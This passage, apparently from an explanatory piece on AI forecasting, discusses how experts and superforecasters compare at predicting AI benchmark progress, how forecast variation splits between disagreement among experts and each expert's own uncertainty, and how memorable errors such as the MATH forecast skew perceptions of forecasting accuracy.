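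It is also hard to know which forecasters to ask. AI experts predicted benchmark results better than superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament, but in 2026 the superforecasters gave the more plausible date for METR's eight-hour mark. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. Across LEAP's questions, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, so a builder who asks only one expert will miss much of the range.

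Finally, people remember some forecasting errors more than others. The MATH forecast became famous because it was so wrong, while few people discuss the forecast for adversarial CIFAR-10, where progress was slower than expected. An older analysis of Metaculus questions on AI found weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Surveys that choose their benchmarks in advance give a fairer picture. In the 2025 survey, two of the five median forecasts were clearly too low, one was too high and two were almost exact.
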